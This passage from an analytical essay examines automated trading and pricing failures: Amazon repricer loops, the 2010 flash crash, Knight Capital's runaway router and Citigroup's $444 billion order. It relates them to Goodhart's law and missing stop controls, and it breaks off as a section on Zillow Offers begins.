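A similar tool failed less dramatically in April 2018. It was designed to cut its user's price to win Amazon's Buy Box, the panel on a product page whose button buys from one default seller. According to Informed Repricer's *Pricing errors for listings that have the Buy Box* (2018), a small change meant to fix database delays left the user's seller ID blank when the program checked who held the Buy Box. The program could no longer detect that it had won, so it kept cutting the price until it reached the user's minimum.

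The fault affected about 200 users, and the engineers took several days and two mistaken patches to find it. This is an unusually clear example of a missing feedback signal, because the objective and the code that pursued it were both fine, but the system never received the signal that it had succeeded. The minimum price also held, so the sellers lost some margin but not their stock.

A minimum price may not protect a seller if the program compares it with the wrong figure. In a thread on Amazon's seller forum, *Amazon price bug my fba items selling for 70% cheaper*, sellers described a fault in which Amazon's data feed added a shipping charge, often £4.49, to goods that shipped free. Their repricing tools lowered the price by £4.49 to compensate. One seller responded by adding £4.49 to every minimum, which suggests that the tool had been counting the nonexistent charge toward the minimum,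 so the item's price could fall up to £4.49 below it. In another thread, *Possible Pricing Error*, a seller reported more than 300 loss-making sales, with £6 items selling for 67p.

People can also feed these programs bad inputs on purpose. A reader's comment under the report by the trade site Tamebay (2014) describes a seller who told a radio program that he cut his prices so that rivals' software would cut theirs. Once the rivals had sold out at the low prices, he raised his again. The story is secondhand, but it is a clear example of the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. Eisen and his friends had thought of similar tricks while they watched the fly book.

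### How common repricing software is

Chen, Mislove and Wilson recorded the prices of 1,641 of Amazon's best-selling products every 25 minutes over four months in 2014 and 2015. They looked for sellers whose prices tracked a target, such as the lowest price on offer, and identified 543 who were very likely using software to set prices. These sellers won the Buy Box more often than others, but prices for the products they sold were more volatile. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), the study found that software helped price roughly a third of the products.

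Newer figures are similar in size. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) estimates that, on average, 31 percent of the sellers competing for a given search term on Amazon use pricing algorithms. It counts any seller whose prices correlate at 0.3 or more with competitors' prices, which is a loose test, since two shops that buy from the same wholesaler might pass it without any software. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 European Commission report in which a majority of online firms tracked competitors' prices and two-thirds of those used software, which amounts to at least a third of online firms. Most of this software still follows if-then rules, and programs that learn, including any that learn to keep prices high, are much rarer in online shops.

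Repricers are common, but many ridiculous prices are just placeholders. Fortune (2020) describes small sellers who set an outrageous price when they run out of stock because it is quicker than taking the listing down. The fly book is a well-established case of a pricing loop because Eisen recorded the ratios between the two sellers' prices, and the prices rose by 27 percent a day, which placeholders would not do.

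### A missing ceiling

Victor Rosenman, whose company Feedvisor sold pricing software, told CNN that a price ceiling would have prevented the price spiral and that he was surprised anyone had left it out. Current tools make a ceiling harder to forget. In the dashboard that Hillenbrand and colleagues built for their experiments, modeled on commercial ones, users set a starting price, a rule for when the seller holds the Buy Box, a rule for when it doesn't, and what to do when the resulting price breaks an upper or lower limit. With a $500 limit on bordeebook's listing, a $100 book would have reached that price in a week and stayed there, so the limit would have contained the error but left the book badly overpriced.

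Sales figures would have been slow to show that the price of an obscure out-of-print book was wrong. Suppose a new copy normally sells about once every two months. Even at a fair price, there is a roughly 40 percent chance of selling nothing in 52 days, so a lack of sales would have been weak evidence of a pricing error. The used copies listed on the same site at $35.54 were a much better clue. A third shop could also have prevented the loop. If it had offered a new copy at a fixed $50, and profnath's rule was to undercut the cheapest new copy, profnath would have stayed just below $50.

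Like the imaginary bookshop, this case is weak evidence of a wrong objective, because both programs followed fixed rules and the simplest fix was a price ceiling. It also doesn't fit Russell's remark about omitted variables, since the variable that went to an extreme was the price, which the rules were written to set.

The textbook's price also harmed almost nobody. Eisen's laboratory could still buy a used copy, and profnath at worst missed a sale or two. The penny prices lasted only about an hour but left some shop owners fearing bankruptcy. An excessive price does nothing until someone agrees to pay it, but buyers rush to a very low one, and the warehouse may ship their orders before the owner finds out.

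## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On an electronic exchange, computers match orders to buy and sell as soon as their prices meet, so an absurd price can lead to an immediate sale, whereas nobody had to pay $23.7 million for the fly book. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell almost 1,000 points, most of it within minutes. Some investors sold shares for a penny each, and others paid as much as $100,000 a share. The index soon recovered much of the loss and closed down 348 points.

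The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash. They released preliminary findings on May 18 and their full report on September 30, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. In the summary reprinted in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the staff trace the crash to one very large order and the algorithm that carried it out. Other researchers have since disputed almost every part of that account.

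### A $4.1 billion order

Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled investors all day before the order arrived, and by 2:30 p.m. Eastern time the Dow was down about 2.5 percent. Buyers were also pulling back from the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis to protect itself against a fall without selling the shares. One contract was worth about $55,000. The E-mini buy orders waiting on the exchange had fallen from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30.

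At 2:32 a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. The staff didn't name the seller, but Fortune's *Last week's flash crash catalyzed by one firm* (2010) had already identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas firm that managed $74 billion. The firm described the trades as part of the normal operation of its funds.

The firm could have asked an intermediary to arrange the sale or had a trader enter the orders by hand, but it chose an execution algorithm. It told the algorithm to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no price at which to stop and no minimum period over which to spread the sales. The 9 percent rate was unremarkable. Lehalle (2013), then head of quantitative research at a large European broker, notes in *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* that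 such algorithms are often told to follow 20 percent of the volume.

Such an order finishes faster when the market is busier. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) reports an average volume of about 2.4 million contracts a day over the three days before May 6, or roughly 5,900 a minute. At nine percent of that volume, the order would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and finished in about two hours and twenty minutes. On May 6 it took about 20 minutes. Within the previous year, the firm had carried out a sale at least as large, using manual trading and several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours.

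### Thirteen minutes and a five-second pause

Buyers absorbed the selling for about nine minutes. They included long-term investors and high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade at great speed and rarely hold much for long. Others were arbitrageurs, who profit when two prices that should match differ. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold either SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, or the shares in the index, which spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market.

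The price hardly changed on balance between 2:32 and 2:41, and nearly all of the drop came in the four and a half minutes after that. In an earlier version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues put the fall from 2:32 to the low point at 5.1 percent. The regulators' staff put the fall from 2:41 alone at more than 5 percent.

By 2:41 the high-frequency traders had built up about 3,300 contracts. Over the next few minutes they sold about 2,000 of them, competing with the sell program for the same buyers, and the price fell by about 3 percent. During that time they bought and sold nearly 140,000 contracts in total, a third of all trading. The sell program responded to the higher volume by sending its orders faster.

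With too few other buyers, the high-frequency traders began rapidly trading contracts with each other, which the staff compared to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The waiting buy orders shrank to $58 million, about 1 percent of their value that morning, and the price fell another 1.7 percent.

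At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. A safeguard triggered such a pause when a chain of orders was about to move the price by more than six index points, a little over half a percent. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then reopened trading with an auction. The price steadied, began to climb, and was almost back to its earlier level by 3:08.

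The staff credit the pause with giving buyers time to return, though one episode can't show that the price would have kept falling without it. The pause lasted five seconds, which is a long time for traders who had been passing contracts around in fractions of a second. The exchange could stop them without knowing the right price.

The sell program continued until about 2:51. It had sold some 35,000 contracts by 2:45. It sold the other 40,000 in the remaining six minutes or so, at roughly two and a half times its earlier average pace, while prices were rising quickly.

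### The collapse in single stocks

As the E-mini began to recover, trading in individual shares got worse. Many firms that supply liquidity in the stock market had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved past a set threshold. At about 2:45 many of these systems paused, and people had to decide whether to restart them. They didn't know whether the prices were real or a data error. They worried that the exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave them with only one side of a transaction, and some feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from trading. Others offered worse prices or smaller quantities, or went back to trading by hand and could follow only a few stocks.

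Firms that normally buy shares directly from small investors sent those investors' sell orders to the exchanges instead. Falling prices also triggered many stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level. Many of these orders were to sell at the best available price, whatever it was. Market makers had to offer to buy and sell at all times, so a firm that didn't want to trade could meet the rule with stub quotes, prices it expected nobody to accept, such as a penny to buy and $100,000 to sell. Once the serious offers for some stocks had gone, the exchanges' computers matched investors' orders with stub quotes.

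The exchange's pause stopped everyone at once, so buy orders could build up before trading resumed. But when a single market maker paused, sell orders continued and met fewer buyers. Each firm's threshold for pausing was a sensible constraint, but together the pauses removed much of the liquidity that all the firms relied on.

Most trading stayed fairly orderly. About two billion shares changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 98 percent of them within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60 percent away from it, and the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator canceled them all that evening. Smaller losses stood. Shares in Procter & Gamble, for example, fell from $60 to $39.37 in about three and a half minutes, according to Lehalle. An investor who sold at the bottom got 34 percent less than a few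 minutes earlier and had no claim under the 60 percent rule. (The SEC soon began a trial of circuit breakers for single stocks, rules that pause trading when a price moves too far too fast.)

Share prices can also jump without a $4.1 billion order. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) reports 5,140 sudden moves in US stocks during four volatile months in 2008 and 2010, each larger than 0.8 percent and lasting less than 1.5 seconds. Slightly more than half were upward. The paper attributes about two-thirds to a type of order that sweeps through the offers on one exchange even if another has better prices further down its list. The average move was only 2.45 percent, much milder than the penny trades, but these moves show that the stock market was already prone to gaps in liquidity.

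### How strong the volume loop was

The staff's account contains a feedback loop: the algorithm sells, other traders pass the contracts on, volume rises, and the algorithm sells faster. A simplified model can illustrate how strongly other traders must respond for this loop to run away. Suppose that trading unrelated to the algorithm comes to B contracts a minute, and that each contract the algorithm sells sets off k further trades within the same minute. If it sells s contracts in one minute, then in the next minute it sells

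0.09 × [B + (1 + k) × s].

Each extra contract sold in one minute therefore adds 0.09(1 + k) contracts to the next minute's sales. This loop gain exceeds 1 only when k is above about 10. The table uses B = 10,000 only for illustration.

| Further trades per contract (k) | Loop gain | Contracts sold in the fifth minute | Minutes to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 989 | 76 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 1,231 | 61 |
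| 5 | 0.54 | 1,867 | 40 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 3,085 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 4,411 | 13 |
| 12 | 1.17 | 6,313 | 9 |

A loop can speed up selling a great deal without running away. With a k of 8, the gain is 0.81, and the algorithm's selling rate would eventually level off at nearly five times what it would be if nobody reacted. The order then takes 20 minutes, about as long as the real one, although a different B would need a different k to give the same result. The model also contains no prices, so it describes how quickly the algorithm sells but not how far the price falls, which depends on how many people are willing to buy.

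Lehalle offers a toy model of where the further trades might come from. In it, market makers buy the algorithm's contracts and sell a matching basket of shares to offset the risk. Other market makers buy most of those shares and offset their own risk by selling E-minis, which adds to the volume the algorithm is following.

The loop weakens whenever an investor buys something and keeps it. If investors keep 10 percent of each batch, 81 percent of the original contracts return to the futures market after one trip through the stock market, and 81 percent of those return after a second. Even an unlimited number of trips would produce fewer than 4.3 further trades for each contract the algorithm sold. To produce more than 10, investors would have to keep less than about 5 percent of each batch.

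Lehalle condenses this into a formula: the gain is 0.08 × N, where N is the number of times that market makers play the game in a minute. (He switches from 9 percent to 8 percent partway through.) He uses the formula to show how explosive the game can be, but selling would explode only if N were more than 12.5. For the values of N that he mentions, 1.1 and 2, the gain is about 0.09 and 0.16, so selling would level off 10 to 20 percent above where it started.

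On 6 May, the response may briefly have been strong enough. In the 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders resold almost everything they bought. But the algorithm based its selling on trading volume over the previous minute, so much of its reaction to that burst would have come after the pause, when the price was already rising. The loop probably made the program sell faster as the price began to fall, but it doesn't explain the final plunge well.

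More elaborate simulations include prices. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge, 2018) uses an agent-based model, in which simulated traders with different strategies send orders to a simulated exchange. The model also includes funds that invest borrowed money. When prices fall, such a fund may have to sell assets to stay within its lender's limits, which pushes prices down further. The paper finds that the danger depends heavily on how the algorithmic traders behave and how the funds manage their borrowing, and that precautions may work better than reactions once a crash has begun.

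In that model's loop, falling prices cause more selling. Waddell & Reed's program couldn't have taken part in such a loop because it disregarded the price, so a fall neither slowed its selling nor sped it up. The stop-loss orders did react to falling prices. Paulin and colleagues tuned their simulated market to produce flash crashes, so the simulation is better evidence that such loops are possible than that one caused the crash of 2010.

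### What the high-frequency traders did

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this with CFTC records that identify the account on each side of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded, classifying those that traded often but held very little on the first three days as intermediaries. They labeled the 16 most active intermediaries high-frequency traders and the rest, nearly 200 on a typical day, market makers. Because these two labels didn't depend on behavior on May 6, an intermediary that suddenly bought and kept thousands of contracts that day would still have counted as an intermediary.

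The high-frequency traders and market makers did not take on enough contracts to absorb the sell program, which had 75,000 to sell. The high-frequency traders as a group never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. Traders who carried larger positions, many of them probably arbitrageurs, bought most of what the long-term buyers didn't want.

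Kirilenko and colleagues then compared, second by second, changes in each group's holdings with changes in price. While the price was falling, this relationship changed significantly for market makers but not for high-frequency traders. So the high-frequency traders kept trading much as they had on the previous three days, when they had never absorbed an imbalance this large.

Their ordinary trading could still make matters worse, because they were unusually good at taking the last buyers at a price just before it fell. On the three earlier days, they made 34 percent of aggressive sales, meaning sales to a buyer whose order was already waiting. They sold 55 percent of the last 100 contracts traded this way before the price ticked down, and 15 percent just after the tick. On a quiet day this costs slower traders a little money, but on May 6 buyers were already scarce.

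In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". In the published version, they claim only that these traders' trading pattern didn't change. The data support that claim well for the E-mini, but they cover only completed trades, so they don't show which orders traders withdrew. The staff based part of their report on the paper's first draft, so the paper doesn't independently confirm the report.

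### The dispute over causes

Nanex, a company that sells market data, rejected the staff's explanation. Waddell & Reed gave Nanex its trading records, which led Nanex to conclude that most of the selling took place during the rebound and that the algorithm "was very well behaved", as ai-CIO reported. The staff's own figures support Nanex on the timing, with 40,000 of the program's 75,000 contracts sold after 2:45. They also show that prices kept recovering while the program sold much faster than before, so a high rate of selling can't by itself explain the fall. But the 35,000 contracts sold before the low point were a lot for a market with so few buyers.

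Nanex also held that the program sold passively. A passive seller posts a price and waits for someone to accept it, instead of selling to a buyer who is already waiting. According to Golub and colleagues, Nanex's view was that the algorithm supplied liquidity and never took any. Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen, who studied the same seller's trades, disagree. Kirilenko and colleagues quote their finding that half of the sell orders were market orders, which accept the best price on offer. A market order to sell uses up a waiting buy order and can push the price down directly. Passive selling isn't harmless either, because it satisfies buyers who might otherwise have bought from someone else.

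Nanex's explanation changed somewhat over time. It pointed to floods of quotes and delays in the data that traders relied on. It also described a sale of $125 million of E-mini futures at 2:42, followed almost instantly by a sale of more than $100 million of exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade like stocks). In an October 2010 statement covered in Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash*, it blamed high-frequency traders. The futures sale was roughly 2,300 contracts, close to the 2,000 that the regulators' staff say high-frequency traders sold between 2:41 and 2:44. The two accounts may partly describe the same trades while disagreeing about their cause. The staff accepted that delayed data had influenced traders but didn't consider it the main cause of the crash.

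Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the link between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down. Normally, when E-minis become cheap compared with SPY, arbitrageurs buy E-minis and sell SPY, which in effect gives the E-mini seller access to the stock market's buyers as well. If arbitrageurs stop, only buyers in the futures market can absorb the sale. But arbitrage firms told the staff that they were still buying E-minis and selling SPY at the time. Both accounts can be true if the firms kept trading but too little to keep the prices aligned.

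Albert Kyle, one of Kirilenko's co-authors, and Anna Obizhaeva estimated how far an order of this size should have moved the price. They used other trading data to estimate the usual effect of large orders, adjusting for how active and volatile a market is. By their estimate, selling the 75,000 contracts should have lowered the price by less than 1 percent, but it fell by about 5 percent. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that unusually fast selling made the temporary effect larger. Their estimate fits the earlier sale, which the same firm had spread over hours, but it doesn't rule out other causes for the rest of the fall.

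In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, and American prosecutors charged him with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of canceling them before anyone accepts them. A large volume of sell orders makes other traders expect the price to fall, so it may drop, and the spoofer can profit. The US authorities said that Sarao's program kept up to $200 million of such orders in the market on May 6, at times more than a fifth of all visible sell orders, and that this contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

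Sarao's plea establishes that he broke the law, but not that he caused the crash. His program had stopped shortly before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar tactics on many days when nothing dramatic happened. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin concluded from detailed order records that his spoofing was highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They found the data consistent with the staff's explanation, which was a large sell order in a market already short of buyers. They also built a simulation in which such an order can produce a flash crash without any news. Anomalies in the data feeds coincided with the start of the crash and the recovery, but they couldn't tell whether these were a cause or a symptom.

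### Volume as a stand-in for liquidity

Waddell & Reed presumably wanted to sell its contracts soon without driving down the price. Each percentage point off the price of the whole order cost it $41 million. The instruction used volume as a proxy for liquidity, which is reasonable on most days because a busy market usually has plenty of buyers. On May 6, much of the volume came from traders who wanted to resell contracts as quickly as they bought them. This is an example of the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which a proxy that works under normal conditions fails under extreme ones. Volume was also misleading as feedback because it included the program's own sales and the trades they set off.

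How much of the crash the instruction explains depends on which account is right. On the staff's account, it explains a good deal of the fall in the E-mini. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net and long-term buyers bought about 50,000. Without the program's 35,000, sales and purchases would have nearly balanced, although some of the buyers may have come only because the price was falling. If Nanex is right that the program sold passively and mostly during the recovery, the instruction explains very little. On Menkveld and Yueshen's account, it explains part of the crash, since the program kept selling while the link to the stock market was failing. Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimate suggests that the size of the order accounts for less than a fifth of the drop, but the rest could still be due to the instruction because it set no limit on speed. Sarao's orders,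 if they had much effect, made the market more fragile before the program's worst minutes.

None of these accounts is enough to explain the penny trades, which had other causes, including the firms' pauses in trading, stub quotes and orders with no lower price limit. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", and that is still the safest conclusion.

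The case is better evidence of a misspecified objective than the bullwhip effect or the textbook, because the firm cared about the price but left it out of the program's instructions. But the program only followed a fixed rule, and the firm could have kept the 9 percent target and added a constraint. The firm had previously used algorithms that took price and time into account, so the fix didn't depend on hindsight.

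A price limit might have stopped the program too late. The price had barely changed by 2:41, so a limit set 2 percent below the starting price would have stopped the program only in the last few minutes of the fall, after it had sold many of its contracts. A limit on selling speed would have applied from the start. At the pace of the firm's earlier sale, the program would have sold at most about 3,400 contracts before the pause, instead of 35,000. The high-frequency traders alone had taken on about 3,400 contracts before they began to sell.

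## Knight Capital and Citigroup: orders that nobody intended

Waddell & Reed's program sold too fast on May 6, 2010, but it stopped once it had sold the 75,000 contracts the firm wanted to sell. On August 1, 2012, a program at the broker Knight Capital kept buying and selling shares after it had filled its customers' orders. In 45 minutes it built up about $6.65 billion of positions that nobody at Knight wanted, and the firm lost more than $460 million on them. Ten years later, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. Regulators investigated both accidents and published unusually detailed findings.

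### How Knight's router failed

Knight, a New Jersey firm, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It sent many of its orders to the exchanges through a router called SMARS, a program that divides a customer's order into smaller ones. If a customer wants 1,000 shares, for example, a router might send out ten orders for 100. It needs a count of the shares it has already bought so that it stops at 1,000.

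The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years. In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers, where an order could still activate it. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each customer order and ended the process when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg, which could still send orders but no longer had a working count to stop it.

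This did no harm until the New York Stock Exchange announced a new program for small investors' orders, due to start on August 1, 2012. Knight wrote code to take part in the program and meant it to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. When the flag was set to yes, a server with the new code would run the new function, but a server with the old code would run Power Peg.

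Knight began installing the new code in stages on July 27. The router ran on eight servers, and a technician missed one of them. Nobody else checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

On August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg on 212 customer orders and kept sending smaller orders for each one, no matter how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received that information.

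The router made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. It averaged roughly 19,000 trades per customer order and 1,500 per second, with about 100 shares in each trade. Knight was left owning about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of 74 others, which means it had sold shares it didn't own and would have to buy them later.

Knight's router repeated a small, ordinary trade with nothing to stop it. This did not require a feedback loop like the one between the two sellers of the fly book, who multiplied each other's prices. The trades lost money largely because they moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10 percent. *Slow Moving Capital and Trade Execution Costs* found that stocks the firm bought heavily rose by about 4 percent, that stocks it sold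 heavily fell by about as much, and that prices took a day to return to normal. Knight had therefore pushed up the prices at which it bought. Large institutions' trading costs also stayed higher for more than a week.

A group of investors rescued Knight with $400 million, but customers were slow to come back, as Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012) reported. Knight merged with Getco, another trading firm, the following July.

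### What could have stopped it

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, its system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Other orders, meant for pre-market trading, triggered these emails, but the underlying fault was the same missed server. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and its staff didn't generally read them.

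Several controls checked orders before they reached the router, but nothing compared the orders leaving it with the orders going in. A price cap didn't apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the opening and were intended for the opening auction.

The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million within the first second. At that pace, even a $100 million limit would have taken effect after about 40 seconds, and if the loss was proportional to the positions, it would have been about $7 million. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies at one of its trading groups.

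Instead, the firm relied on people watching a monitor. Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but the monitor couldn't block orders and raised no alarm. It didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them already. When trading was heavy, it fell behind and gave inaccurate figures.

Knight also had no procedure telling its technicians when to disconnect a faulty system. They looked for the fault while the router kept trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is a sensible response to most software faults, but here it made things worse, because flagged orders then activated the old Power Peg code on those servers as well.

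Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in a smaller accident, when one of its desks kept using data from a weekend test after trading resumed on Monday. The firm fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send orders by mistake.

### The market access rule

By the time of the accident, US law already required brokers to guard against this kind of error. The SEC proposed Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in January 2010 and adopted it that November. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, whether for themselves or for customers. The text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls reasonably designed to reject three sorts of order:

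- orders that would take the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit
- orders whose price or size is out of line, singly or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The controls have to act before an order reaches the market. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains why with a hypothetical malfunction in which an algorithm repeats an order for 300 shares, priced at $20 each, 1,000 times a second. If nobody notices for two minutes, it enters 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Knight's trades were smaller, but its malfunction lasted more than 20 times as long.

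Knight had reviewed its own controls and concluded that it complied with the market access rule. It had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

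A finance scholar's blog post, jrvarma.in's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, disagrees with the regulator's reasoning. It argues that the biggest failure was not retesting Power Peg in 2005, five years before the rule existed. It also questions whether the router needed its own controls when other parts of the system had already checked the orders. As an analogy, the post argues that it would be absurd for software to ask for a customer's password again at every step.

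The comparison works for a bad order that arrives from outside. But Knight's 212 orders were fine when they reached the router, and the error arose inside it, so only a check on the router's output could have caught it. A separate program between the router and the exchanges could have run that check.

Citigroup's London brokerage later had a similar failure, described in the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. In January 2021, the business asked to switch off router checks that another system already performed. Because of a bug, this also switched off the router's check for duplicate orders. In May, the router began generating about 600 orders a second in a single share. The exchange noticed at 2:27 p.m., and staff stopped the router by 2:45, after 1,066,493 orders. At that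 rate, it had been generating them for about half an hour. Citigroup's monitoring staff had received no warning because the warnings came from the disabled check.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

The larger accident came a year later, on May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain. The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The order screen accepted either a dollar value or a quantity, in units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion.

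One figure on the screen, normally the quantity multiplied by the index price, should have revealed the mistake. That morning the price data was missing, and the software used −1 instead. The trader looked for 58 million, saw minus 58 million, and carried on. Other fields displayed the true value, but the trader didn't check them.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some came from hard blocks, which are limits that a trader can't override. The rest came from soft blocks, and the trader overrode all of these with one click. One of the soft blocks was a $100 million limit on the value of the whole basket, but its message showed no total because of the missing data. A final box showed the total value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

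The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, follows the order through the firm's systems.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never stopped by a control | 42 | $24.6 billion |

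Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader canceled the order at 9:10 a.m., about 14 minutes after sending it. An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The firm sold less than 1 percent of the orders that reached the market-facing system, partly because the trader had chosen an execution algorithm that spread the sales over the rest of the day. The slow pace gave the trader time to notice that a position expected to be $1.075 billion long was $800 million short and growing. Waddell & Reed had set no minimum period for its sales in 2010.

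The staff monitoring for errors didn't catch this one. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As the market fell, the covering team called trading desks and read the news to find out why. A third team emailed the covering team 20 minutes after the cancellation, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the value of a whole basket. Its $2 billion limit applied to each stock separately, so hundreds of smaller orders that added up to $196 billion could pass it. The equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on baskets since 2013, and by 2022 had set it at $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have canceled the whole basket. Citigroup installed one there 11 days after the accident.

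The weakness was already known. In August 2020 the PRA wrote to firms about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. The same month, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks. The two regulators fined the firm about £62 million in total. It was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised on the case.

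### Sound objectives and missing stops

Knight's objective for its router, to fill customers' orders, was a good one. The router kept trading after it had filled them because a software error prevented it from registering completed orders. A more carefully worded objective, such as filling orders at the lowest cost, would not have prevented this.

Citigroup is a harder case, because its software mostly did what the trader told it to do. The instruction misstated what the trader wanted, so the case technically meets the definition of objective misspecification. But the trader would have corrected the number on noticing it, and eventually did, whereas AI researchers worry about objectives that people have considered and still believe to be right. A typing error is a reason to check inputs, but it is weak evidence about how well people can describe what they want. Neither firm's system was an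 optimizer, so neither accident tests Russell's remark about omitted variables.

Both cases are much better evidence about stopping signals. Nobody can be sure what a different instruction would have achieved in the flash crash, but the $4 billion block at Citigroup in New York provides an unusually clear comparison. That limit was almost 70 times the intended order and would still have stopped the mistaken one, so whoever set it didn't need to know the right size for a trade. The pop-up provides a second comparison within a single order, since the hard blocks stopped $248 billion at entry and the soft ones stopped nothing.

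Warnings failed in both firms because the systems kept trading unless somebody intervened. Staff at Knight had 97 emails and a monitor, and staff at Citigroup had hundreds of alerts, but no automatic control stopped all the trading. Unlike market-wide halts, such controls operate inside a single firm, and they need regular review. Citigroup had one that suspended trading in a stock if its price moved 5 percent. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, the firm raised the threshold to 15 percent and didn't review that level again until after the accident. At 5 percent, the control would have suspended more of the orders.

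Firms have improved since then, though unevenly. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. Many could block an order before it left the firm's own servers, but some hadn't clearly assigned responsibility for the controls. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that the regulator warned banks in November 2026 about failures that had led to unintended trading positions.

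## Zillow Offers: buying houses at an algorithm's price

In 2021 the property website Zillow overpaid for thousands of houses. Its software estimated what houses would sell for, and the company made cash offers based on the estimates. That November it closed the home-buying business and warned of losses of more than half a billion dollars. The cause wasn't forgotten code, as at Knight, or a typing error, as at Citigroup. People still disagree about how much of the losses was due to the software and how much to the managers who raised its offers.

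### From an estimate to a cash offer

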